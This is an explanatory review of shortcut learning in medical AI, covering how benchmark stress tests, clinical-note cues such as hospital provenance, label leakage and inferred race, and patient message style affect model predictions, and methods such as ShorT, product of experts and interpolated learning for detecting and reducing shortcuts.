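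Errors also compound across answer options, as they do across a trial's eligibility criteria. If a model correctly rejects each wrong option 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it would reject two out of two wrong options 62% of the time and three out of three 49% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that when they added wrong options, GPT-5.2's rate of choosing "None of the above" fell three to four times as fast as its ordinary accuracy. Some of that difference would be expected from compounding errors.

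The wording of the escape option also mattered. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The researchers treat all three wordings as ways of declining to give a wrong answer, and they interpret the lower rates as a lack of humility. But a model that has worked out the diagnosis and found it missing from the options does know the answer, so "I don't know" would be false, and none of the other options would be accurate either.

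The paper defines a "humility deficit" as accuracy when the correct option is present minus the rate of choosing "None of the above" when it is absent. The deficit grew with model size in the Gemma and Llama families. A model that guesses at random has a deficit of zero, because it picks each option equally often in both versions. Part of the growth therefore comes from larger models' higher accuracy when the correct option is present, but choosing "None of the above" only about 25% of the time when it is absent is still poor performance.

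### When a lower score needs no shortcut

Guo and colleagues also left the correct option in place and added wrong ones. Accuracy fell with each addition, which they describe as models struggling to tell signal from noise. A simpler explanation fits most of the published figures. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses on the rest, its accuracy with *n* options is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

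Going from two options to three then lowers the expected score by (1 − *k*)/6, and going from three to four lowers it by half as much, (1 − *k*)/12. On MedQA, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model lost 14 points and then 7, and the largest lost 7 and then 4. These are almost exactly the losses expected for *k* = 0.16 and *k* = 0.58, respectively. On the JAMA cases, the largest model lost 10 points and then 7, where the formula gives 10 and then 5. The extra options may have misled it.

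Scoring can also create a false drop in accuracy. Warner and colleagues noticed that grading programs marked some correct answers wrong because the model had ignored the required format, so they wrote a more tolerant program. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Similar grading errors might contribute to an odd result in CLEAR, where asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 10 to 13 points on all three sets of questions. The drop could also be real, since Wu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting lowered most models' scores on clinical text.

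### Answering image questions without the image

Some exam questions come with an X-ray, a photograph or a heart tracing. If a model can answer them without the image, a high score is weak evidence that it can read images.

How much the image matters depends on the source of the questions. On 1,141 questions from JAMA, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. On 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Clinicians who rated the two sets judged that the text alone was enough for most of the JAMA questions.

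A harder test used about 175 of the journal questions that people had selected because answering them required the image. Each question has five options, so a model without the image should score about 20%. The table shows the accuracy of four models from 2025 on the original questions and after changes to the options.

| Version of the question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
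| Text only, original options | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 33.7% |
| Text only, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Text only, all four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| With image, original options | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| With image, all four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 85.1% |

The first row shows that the models got useful information from the text and the answer options. Using that information may be partly legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely than others. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer without the image, which is arguably the right response.

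Reordering the options made little difference. GPT-5's score dropped by 5.7 points, or ten questions, and o4-mini's did not change. Replacing the wrong options with new ones brought all four models down to chance. The original wrong options must therefore have helped the models guess, probably because some of them fitted the text poorly. If the models had simply memorized the correct answers, they should still have recognized those answers among the new options.

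With the image, the same replacement raised accuracy by 25 to 27 points, evidently because the new wrong options were easy to reject for a model that could see the picture. GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it on otherwise identical questions, so the difference must have come from the image. The models used the pictures, although they could also guess from the text without them. Because the same replacement had opposite effects with and without the image, the results of a stress test depend heavily on the new options that researchers choose.

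Another test swapped the image for one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Because the text still described the original patient, the history and the image could point to different diagnoses, and a doctor might hesitate over such a case. Some errors may have come from ignoring the new image and others from weighing it against the text, but the drop in accuracy does not show how many came from each.

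In the Spanish exams, newer models did worse on image questions than on others, whether or not they received the images. In the medicine exam, where they received the images, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high on image questions (an odds ratio of 0.33). In the nursing and pharmacy exams, where they did not receive the images, the odds were about a ninth as high (0.11). At these ratios, a model that gets 95% of other questions right would get roughly 86% of image questions right with the images and 68% without them. The second figure is still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the text alone must often have been enough to answer the question.

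The 86% and 68% scores come from different exams, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the images helped. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving models the medicine exam's 24 image questions with and without the images. Several configurations got all 24 right with the images, and accuracy generally fell without them, most of all in smaller models. The exam teachers got all 24 right from the text alone, so a perfect score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can interpret an image.

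### Rewording and irrelevant details

If models recognize MedQA's cases by their phrasing, rewording the cases should lower the models' scores. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 512 of the benchmark's diagnostic cases in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*. They tested three changes separately: a language model rewrote the cases less formally, a program replaced common words with abbreviations such as "pt" for "patient", or the researchers inserted ten medically irrelevant sentences at random points.

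They also removed the answer options and asked nine models to name the diagnosis. The study tests whether a model can pick out the relevant facts in a case, but not whether it relies on cues in the options.

Irrelevant sentences lowered scores the most. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.9% to 29.5%, the largest drop in the study, and Mixtral 8x7B fell from 40.5% to 34.9%. Blank space of the same length left both models' scores almost unchanged, so length alone did not cause the drops. A single irrelevant sentence lowered Llama's score by 3.5 points, and five lowered it about as much as ten. Ten sentences in one block lowered scores less than ten scattered through the case.

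These drops are better evidence of a real weakness than the drops seen when the correct answer is removed, because the right diagnosis stays the same. One clinician reviewed the sentences inserted into 51 cases and found none that should affect the diagnosis. Another reviewed 51 rewritten cases and found no change in meaning. With samples of that size, up to about 7% of the cases could still have a problem. The weakness also has a different cause from a shortcut in the benchmark. A model distracted by an irrelevant sentence gives weight to something it should ignore, but it may not have learned to do so from MedQA.

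The larger models held up much better. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost little accuracy when the researchers added irrelevant sentences. DeepSeek-R1 was also robust to abbreviations and rewriting, so its performance on these cases does not seem to depend on MedQA's exact wording. The two models the researchers studied most closely, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, date from 2024 and 2023.

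## What do shortcuts do when a model reads real patient notes?

The wording of a patient's notes can reveal which hospital they came from, what the doctors have already decided and whether the patient is Black or White. Models trained on notes can rely on these cues instead of the patient's condition, and the errors may appear only when the model is used in a new setting. Large language models also react to details that should not matter. In a 2025 study, rewriting patients' messages in a more colourful tone changed the models' self-care advice 13 percentage points more often than repeating the original messages did.

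### A cue that reverses

MedNLI's premises describe intensive care patients, so a hypothesis that the patient is well is usually a contradiction, whereas most such statements are true of healthy outpatients.

Suppose a model has to judge 1,000 statements like "kidney function is normal" in intensive care and another 1,000 in the clinic, and that 840 are false in intensive care but only 100 in the clinic. The table compares a model that always follows the cue and answers "false" with one that reads the record correctly for 80% of the statements and answers "false" for the rest.

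| | Intensive care | Outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 840 | 100 |
| Correct answers, cue only | 840 (84%) | 100 (10%) |
| Correct answers, reading plus cue | 968 (97%) | 820 (82%) |

The second model looks excellent in intensive care, but in the clinic its errors rise from 32 to 180. In all of them, it reports a normal finding as abnormal, which could lead to needless tests.

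### Which hospital wrote the note?

Researchers often pool notes from several hospitals because one hospital seldom has enough labelled examples. If staff at two hospitals write notes differently and a label is more common at one of them, a model trained on the pooled notes can learn to recognize the hospital and predict the label from how common it is there. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) call this risk confounding by provenance in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*.

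The data are 4,405 social history sections, where clinicians record matters such as smoking, work and housing. Of the 2,528 sections from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, 41.1% documented current or past drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of the 1,877 from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. The gap probably reflects how the dataset's creators selected notes, so learning it would teach a model little about patients.

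Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,000 notes in which the rate of drug abuse was 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, a MIMIC-to-Washington ratio of 0.4. They tested the classifiers on sets of 500 notes in which that ratio ranged from 0 to 10. The overall rate of drug abuse and each hospital's share of the notes stayed the same, so only the link between hospital and drug abuse changed.

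The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 if a classifier ranks every note that documents drug abuse above every note that does not. For a classifier based only on which words were present, the area fell from 0.95 to 0.87 as drug abuse became relatively more common in the MIMIC notes. The loss is moderate, probably because many social history sections state outright whether the patient uses drugs.

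The correction they tested, backdoor adjustment, comes from research on causal inference. The classifier receives the hospital's identity during training, so it has less reason to attach the difference in rates to words that are typical of one hospital. When it judges a new note, it makes one prediction for each hospital and averages them:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z),

where *y* is drug abuse, *x* is the text, *z* is the hospital and P(*z*) is that hospital's share of the training notes. Suppose that a note would get a probability of 0.7 if it came from Washington and 0.4 if it came from MIMIC, and that 60% of the training notes came from Washington. The adjusted probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, whichever hospital wrote the note.

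With this adjustment, the area stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. When drug abuse became much more common in the MIMIC notes, the adjusted classifier beat the ordinary one by 0.02 to 0.04. When drug abuse became even more concentrated in the Washington notes than in training, the ordinary classifier was better by 0.01 to 0.02, because the hospital cue was then correct more often. The adjustment therefore helps if the link between hospital and drug abuse weakens or reverses, and slightly reduces performance if the link strengthens.

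Better representations of the text did not remove the problem. In a 2023 follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues used two language models to turn the notes into numerical summaries, then fitted a line showing how much performance fell as the ratio rose. In one setting, the slope was 0.028 for Sentence-BERT, 0.016 for a plain list of the words present and 0.013 for Llama 2. According to the abstract, language models have some built-in robustness, but the results section reports no innate advantage over word lists. The researchers fed the summaries to a simple classifier, so the study does not show how a current model would behave if prompted with the notes directly.

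Prompted models also have problems with this task. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) investigates the false associations large language models make when they classify drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. It tests suspected trigger words by removing them from the notes.

The best-known precedent is the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize hospitals from their chest X-rays. A newer imaging study, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026), shows that a recognizable source does harm when the training data links it to the disease. The study used scans made with light and ultrasound, and its models could tell two devices of the same type apart perfectly, even after the images had been corrected. A model trained to detect artery disease on data that linked the disease to one device did well only on test data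 with a similar link. A model trained without the link performed steadily on every test set, although the devices were just as easy to recognize.

### When the notes give away the answer

A treatment can reveal the diagnosis that a model is supposed to predict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and doctors have already given antibiotics to 90 of them and to 45 of the other 900. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever the notes mention antibiotics finds 90% of the cases and classifies 94.5% of all patients correctly. But it misses the ten pneumonia patients whose doctors had not yet given them antibiotics, who had the most to gain from a warning.

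This fault is called label leakage. *Label leakage unmasked* defines it as the use of predictors that contain information derived from the outcome or caused by it, and lists treatment decisions as one source. The paper focuses on autism screening, where some public datasets derive the label from a questionnaire score. A model given the questionnaire's answers only has to reconstruct the scoring rule to predict the label.

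Diagnosis codes are another source of shortcuts. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* criticizes studies that use a hospital stay's codes to predict what happens during that stay, because staff finalize the codes only after discharge. For example, a model given a code for brain death can easily predict that the patient died. The documentation for MIMIC-III and its successor warns against using codes this way.

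In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021), van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by reconstructing what doctors knew when a patient arrived. They took discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and kept only sections such as the main complaint, medical history, medications on admission and physical exam. Some still contained phrases such as "patient deceased", so the researchers filtered those out too. This left 48,745 notes, about 10% of them from stays in which the patient died.

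Such filters cannot remove all hindsight. A doctor who completes the history after making a diagnosis may emphasize the symptoms that fit it. The medication list also reveals existing conditions, since a patient who takes insulin almost certainly has diabetes.

The notes already mentioned most of the diagnoses that the models had to predict. The researchers' own model, CORe, had an AUC of 0.871 for the mentioned diagnoses and 0.824 for the others, so it did more than copy diagnoses from the notes. However, a drug or test result in the notes may have revealed some of the unmentioned ones.

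Leakage can also occur during pretraining. DischargeBERT had the highest score for predicting death, 0.845 compared with 0.840 for CORe, but its developers had pretrained it on complete MIMIC-III discharge summaries, including those of the test patients. Van Aken and colleagues think this probably helped it.

CORe scored well despite a serious gap in what it had learned. In an error analysis of 20 notes, life-threatening vital signs, such as a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C), did not raise the model's estimate of the risk of death.

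### Similar scores, different behaviour

To find out which details such models use, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, changed only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity, one at a time, in 9,829 admission notes. They then compared the average predictions of three models with similar AUCs for predicting death: 0.826 for BioBERT, 0.840 for CORe and 0.843 for PubMedBERT.

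CORe's estimates of the risk of death followed the death rates by age in its training data, including peaks with no medical explanation. BioBERT's estimates barely changed between the ages of 18 and 89 but rose for the oldest patients. To protect privacy, MIMIC-III replaces ages above 89 with the tag "Age over 90", and BioBERT seems to have linked that tag to higher risk without learning how risk changes with age. It might therefore miss the higher risk when a hospital's own notes say "93-year-old" instead.

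Templates can create similar cues. If only one clinic's template contains the line "patient counselled on substance use", the line identifies the clinic even when the patient has never used drugs. Doctors also often start a new note by copying the previous day's. If "possible pneumonia" stays in the notes for a week after a scan has ruled it out, a model that responds to repeated mentions will treat the repetition as evidence of pneumonia.

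Changing the patient's gender or ethnicity in the notes had small average effects on the predicted risk of death. Describing patients as transgender lowered the predicted risk in all three models. In PubMedBERT, for example, it was 0.326, compared with 0.335 for women. The training data included only seven transgender patients, and the researchers suspect that the models had linked the word with youth. Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk by at most 0.008. But these are averages over thousands of notes, so increases for some patients may have cancelled out decreases for others.

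PubMedBERT had the best scores but was the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity when predicting diagnoses. On average, it estimated the risk of death at about 0.33, roughly three times the actual rate. AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it does not measure this error.

### Race in notes that do not mention it

A model can infer a patient's race from notes that don't explicitly mention it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, collected nursing notes on 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III and 29,807 at Columbia University's hospital in New York, all of whom identified as Black or White. They deleted explicit terms for race and trained models to predict it from the remaining text. The best model had an AUC of 0.83 on the MIMIC notes and 0.78 on the Columbia notes. After they removed the 25 words most predictive of each race from the MIMIC notes, the AUC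 was still 0.73.

Some of the clues were medical conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure. Other clues are harder to justify. Words such as "reddened" and "bruising" predicted that the patient was White, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. If nurses overlook bruises on darker skin, a model that reads only their notes will miss them too. "Difficult" appeared in the MIMIC notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients, and could describe either a vein or the person. In one test, adding the words "loving and caring" about a patient's family changed a model's prediction from Black to White.

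Adam and colleagues also showed 42 physicians ten notes: four on which a model had identified the patient's race correctly, four on which it had been wrong and two on which it was undecided. The physicians guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and usually described their answer as a complete guess. The paper concludes that people cannot detect what the models detect, but the model also did no better than chance on these ten notes, so they are a poor basis for comparing it with physicians.

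A simulation shows how the hidden information can affect care. Researchers took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and randomly gave half the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They then made up past treatment decisions that favoured White patients and trained a model to reproduce them from the notes, without giving it the patients' race. When 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients had been treated in the made-up decisions, the model's recommended treatment rates for the two groups differed by about 3 points. When the gap in past decisions was 30 points, the gap in recommendations was nearly 10 points.

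The model passed on about a third of the bias. Because the condition was random, the notes held no information about who needed treatment, and the gap must have come from signs of race in the text. Real notes also record medical reasons for a decision, so in practice a model could pass on a larger or smaller share of the bias.

Van Aken and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on MIMIC-III had biases related to patients' insurance status, language, gender and ethnicity.

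### Typing errors, tone and gender in patients' messages

Patients also write to AI systems directly, and how they write can affect the advice they get. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this with 61 questions from fictional cancer patients, whose records GPT-4 had generated, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, so that gender should not affect the answer.

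The researchers altered each text in nine ways. They had a language model swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the message sound uncertain ("I think I've developed a rash") or make it colourful ("Oh god, I've developed a rash"). A program made the other five changes: exclamation marks in place of full stops, all capitals, all lower case, wrong or extra letters at 3% of positions, and stray spaces or line breaks at 1.5%.

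GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered every version three times. The smaller Llama model then extracted three pieces of advice from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, whether to see a clinician and whether to use further clinical resources. A model's advice can change even when the message doesn't, so the researchers subtracted the changes that appeared when they repeated the same message. The table shows the remaining change in advice on managing at home, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

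| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

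The last column uses clinicians' answers, which were available for 60% to 80% of the cases. Colourful language had the largest effect. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as most other alterations, but the shift towards less care was too small to distinguish from chance. Advice on the other two questions changed less, mostly by under 3 points.

The paper reports that overall accuracy on these messages stayed the same even though wrong reductions in care became more common. If so, the models must have made fewer errors of the opposite kind, such as sending people to a doctor unnecessarily, and this shift can't be seen from accuracy alone.

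The alterations affected women more than men. After most of them, advice about whether to see a clinician changed more often for women, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but the models were more likely to wrongly tell women they could do so. With stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. But the men and women in these datasets had different illnesses, which may explain part of the gap.

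The researchers also removed gender from the messages and had each model predict it. The best model was right only 55% of the time, but the advice still differed between patients predicted to be male and those predicted to be female. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the gender a model infers affects its advice. The predictions may also reflect the illness itself. Among the cancer patients, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of those it predicted to be female.

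In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly based on US medical licensing questions. The researchers presented each case as a written description and as a conversation in which GPT-4 played the patient. They left out the two changes of tone because clinicians had written the cases. The other seven alterations lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The average loss was almost the same in multi-turn conversations (7.6 points) as with written descriptions (7.5 points), although the paper says that conversation makes the problem worse.

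The exact figures warrant caution. The printed example of a message with stray spaces also contains the word "male" in odd places, and the example with gender removed still lists the patient's gender as male. If these faults are in the test data too, some of the effects attributed to spacing may come from gender. An appendix repeats the first experiment with the models' randomness turned off. The appendix is written as if advice on unaltered messages never changed, but its table gives a baseline of 24%. Measured against that baseline, colourful language added only 1.5 points on the self-care question, and swapping gender had the largest effect, at 8.5 points.

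The uncertain tone can also change the medical content, since a patient who only thinks there is a rash has given weaker evidence of one, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently. Capital letters and stray spaces are cleaner tests of style. The researchers chose the alterations to represent groups such as anxious patients, people with limited English and people unused to computers, but no one from those groups wrote the altered messages. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be less affected by these changes.

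This sensitivity is broader than shortcut learning. The word "normal" pushes a model trained on MedNLI towards one answer, but a stray space has no obvious link to any diagnosis. Gourabathina and colleagues describe their result as general brittleness and do not claim that a particular alteration always pushes the advice in the same direction.

### When is a correlation legitimate evidence?

Older patients are more likely to die in hospital, so a model that estimates this risk should use age. Van Aken and colleagues wanted their model to learn the effect of age and gender without overestimating it. How much a model should rely on a general pattern depends on where the model is used and what else the notes contain.

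Bayes' rule gives the odds that a statement is false after reading the notes. It multiplies the odds before reading them by how much more likely the evidence is if the statement is false than if it is true. In the intensive care example, the starting odds that the statement "kidney function is normal" is false are 840 to 160, or 5.25. Suppose a clinician wrote in the notes that recent blood tests were "unremarkable", which is four times as likely if the patient's kidneys are normal as if they are not. The odds fall to 5.25/4 ≈ 1.3, a 57% chance that the statement is false. In the clinic, the odds start at 100 to 900 and fall to about 0.03, a 3% chance.

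Doubt is reasonable in intensive care, but a model that applies the same starting odds in the clinic will be badly wrong. If the notes include a full set of normal kidney tests from the same day, the starting odds should hardly matter in either setting. A model that still answers "false" because of the word "normal" is using a shortcut in both.

The purpose of a prediction matters too, and the same information can be evidence for one question and a shortcut for another.

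| Information | Legitimate evidence | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Estimating the risk of death on admission | Assuming that an old patient has dementia when the notes record normal memory tests |
| Sex | Giving men a lower risk of urinary infection, as BioBERT did | Telling a woman to stay at home with symptoms for which a man would be sent to a doctor |
| Antibiotics | Listing the patients already being treated for an infection | Claiming to detect an infection before doctors suspect it |
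| Insurance | Estimating length of stay so that a hospital can plan its beds | Deciding how long a patient needs to stay |

A correlation can also hold everywhere and still be wrong to use. Adam and colleagues cite research in which Black patients in emergency departments were about 30% less likely than White patients to be prescribed relief for acute pain. If that were true at every hospital, a model that used race would score better when tested against past prescriptions, even though it would be predicting what doctors prescribed rather than what patients needed.

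## How can shortcuts be found and reduced?

Each test for shortcuts changes one thing about a model's input or setting, so a model can pass it and still rely on a cue that the test leaves in place. Several training methods make models rely less on such cues, but they require access to the model's weights and often lower ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. When retraining isn't possible, prompts can also reduce errors, though much of the problem remains.

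### What each test can miss

| Test | What it checks | What a pass does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the premise | Whether the hypothesis alone gives away the label | Cues that depend on both texts, such as shared words |
| Delete nouns, verbs or other word classes | Whether accuracy survives without information that a reader would need | Cues in the deleted words |
| Alter the meaning | Whether the answer changes when the correct label does | Cues that the alterations leave intact |
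| Move to another hospital | Whether accuracy depends on one hospital's habits | Habits that both hospitals share, such as giving antibiotics before recording a diagnosis |
| Compare subgroups | Whether the model makes more errors for some patients | Shortcuts that harm every group equally |

A model can also fail a test for shortcuts without using one. Accuracy may fall at a new hospital because its patients are harder to assess, and a gap between subgroups may come from poorer records for one group. Subgroup gaps are especially hard to interpret when the attribute that defines the groups, such as age, is also legitimate evidence about disease.

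### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, propose a method for this case, which they call ShorT. They count an attribute's influence as a shortcut if it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. In their main example, models look for an effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, and the attribute is age. The method has five steps:

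1. Train a model to detect effusions. Then freeze it and train a simple predictor to estimate the patient's age from the model's internal representation of the X-ray. A smaller average error means that the model encodes age more strongly.
2. Add a second output that predicts age and train the model on both tasks, multiplying the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, and a negative one (gradient reversal) weakens it.
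3. Repeat this with 25 factors and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 models.
4. Measure how well each model detects effusions and how much its error rates vary with age.
5. Check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

Although patients with effusions were only about three years older on average than the others, models that encoded age more strongly tended to be slightly less fair. The rank correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.22, where a larger error means weaker encoding. When the researchers widened the age gap to 11 years by removing X-rays from the training data, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they matched the ages instead, the correlation was no longer significant, and the models detected effusions as well as before.

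How strongly a model encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to how much its performance varies with age. Among models that could estimate age to within about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the matched data and by 47% after training on the skewed data. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) also separates encoding from harm, comparing how often chest X-ray models classify sick patients as healthy before and after erasing demographic information from the models' representations.

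ShorT's negative results are less convincing. A skin disease model was worse at recognizing acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between this gap and how strongly the model encoded age, and concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. The correlation was −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.02. That range includes the −0.22 they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusions. They also warn that ShorT detects a shortcut without measuring its impact, and that small subgroups can make the result misleading.

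### Could shortcut testing work on text?

To use ShorT on clinical notes, developers would need a model they can retrain many times and a record of the attribute being tested for every patient. They would also have to confirm that gradient reversal weakens the model's encoding of that attribute, which may be difficult when, for example, the patient's age appears explicitly in the note. The hospital where the note was written would be a good attribute to start with, but negation would be a bad choice because the model needs to represent it to do the task.

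An audit of the data can suggest other attributes that a model might use as shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) examined passages that might contain stigmatizing language about patients. For judgments about patients' compliance and about their appearance or demeanour, clinical specialty was a stronger candidate for a shortcut than race or sex.

No published study appears to have applied the full ShorT procedure to clinical text, but *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) comes close. It applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, to two small Gemma 2 models and found a feature in each that responded to mentions of Black patients. These features also responded to problematic associations such as cocaine use.

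The researchers then strengthened this feature while the models judged whether 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race, so reading a model's explanation would not have revealed the cause.

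This experiment shows that the feature can change an answer, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers amplified it artificially. On more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient should get pain relief, switching off all the race features they had found barely changed the models' answers. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in these tasks. If so, nobody could remove race without also affecting those concepts.

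### Training against a biased model

Developers who know about a cue can train a model to rely on it less. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model that uses nothing but the cue. They then train the main model in combination with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label *k*:

p̂ₖ = pₖbₖ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ,

where *p* comes from the main model, *b* from the bias-only model, and the sum covers all the labels. This combination is a product of experts. Training adjusts only the main model, and developers later use that model alone.

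He, Zha and Wang (2019) arrive at the same formula in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. Their method adds the two models' scores before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose a hypothesis-only model reads "Kidney function is normal" and gives probabilities of 0.1 for entailment, 0.1 for neutral and 0.8 for contradiction. The main model is still untrained and gives each label a probability of one third, so the combined probabilities are also 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The training signal that raises the correct label's score is 1 minus that label's combined probability.

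| Training method | Premise reports kidney failure (contradiction) | Premise reports normal kidney tests (entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 | 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 |
| Product of experts | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| Reweighting | 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13 | 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.60 |

With a product of experts, the main model learns little from the pair that the cue already explains and much more from the pair where the cue is wrong. Suppose the main model later gives the second pair probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Multiplying these by the bias-only model's probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gives 0.09, 0.005 and 0.04, so the combined probability of entailment is 0.09/0.135 ≈ 0.67. The main model has to give entailment a very high probability to outweigh the cue. Reweighting is simpler. It multiplies the ordinary training signal from each pair by 1 minus the bias-only model's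 probability for the correct label.

The product assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues built an artificial dataset that broke this assumption. The main model learned to detect when the cue was unreliable and cancel it out, which left the model biased in the opposite direction. A variant that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each item avoided this.

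Clark and colleagues also trained BERT on MultiNLI with a bias-only model based on shared words. Multiplying the two models' predictions during training raised accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9% on the pairs that McCoy and colleagues designed to defeat word-overlap rules, but lowered it by 1.3 points on ordinary MultiNLI items. Reweighting raised accuracy on the McCoy pairs to 69.2% and lowered it by only 0.7 points on the ordinary items.

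How much the main model's score drops depends on which features the bias-only model uses. In He and colleagues' tests on MultiNLI, BERT's score fell by 0.2 points with a hypothesis-only model and by 2.8 points with one that used features such as shared words and negation. A weaker network's score fell by 13.4 points with the same features. Such features also carry real information about meaning, and the main model gets less training on that too. Discarding every item that the hypothesis-only model got right lowered BERT's score by 19 points.

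### Worst-off groups and interpolated learning

Another approach, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), divides the training data into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation. It then improves whichever group the model handles worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss on group *g*. Ordinary training minimizes the average over all items, so a small group has little influence.

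Group DRO requires developers to define the groups, and the methods of Clark and He require them to know roughly where the cue is. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids the need for such prior knowledge by using a weak general-purpose model as the bias-only model, since a weak model tends to learn the easiest cues.

Interpolated learning does not need a list of cues either. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use a small model's mistakes to find "minority" items, where the usual cues probably fail. During training, they mix the main model's representation of each remaining item with that of a minority item with the same label:

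z = (1 − λ) f(x_majority) + λ f(x_minority),

where *f* turns an item into a list of numbers and λ is a random value between 0 and 0.5. For example, the method might mix a contradiction that contains "no" with one that does not. The label stays correct, but "no" becomes a less reliable guide to it.

The table gives their results for BERT trained on MultiNLI.

| Method | Ordinary MultiNLI items | McCoy and colleagues' pairs | Training time |
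|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 4 hours |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 6 hours |
| Product with a weak general model | 83.8% | 71.8% | 6 hours |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | – |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6% | 75.6% | 5 hours |

Interpolated learning had the smallest loss of ordinary accuracy and the largest gain, and it also helped larger models with up to 3 billion parameters. The loss can be much greater on other tasks. On a dataset of abusive tweets, ordinary accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.8% with interpolated learning, 76.2% with group DRO and 69.5% with a product of experts.

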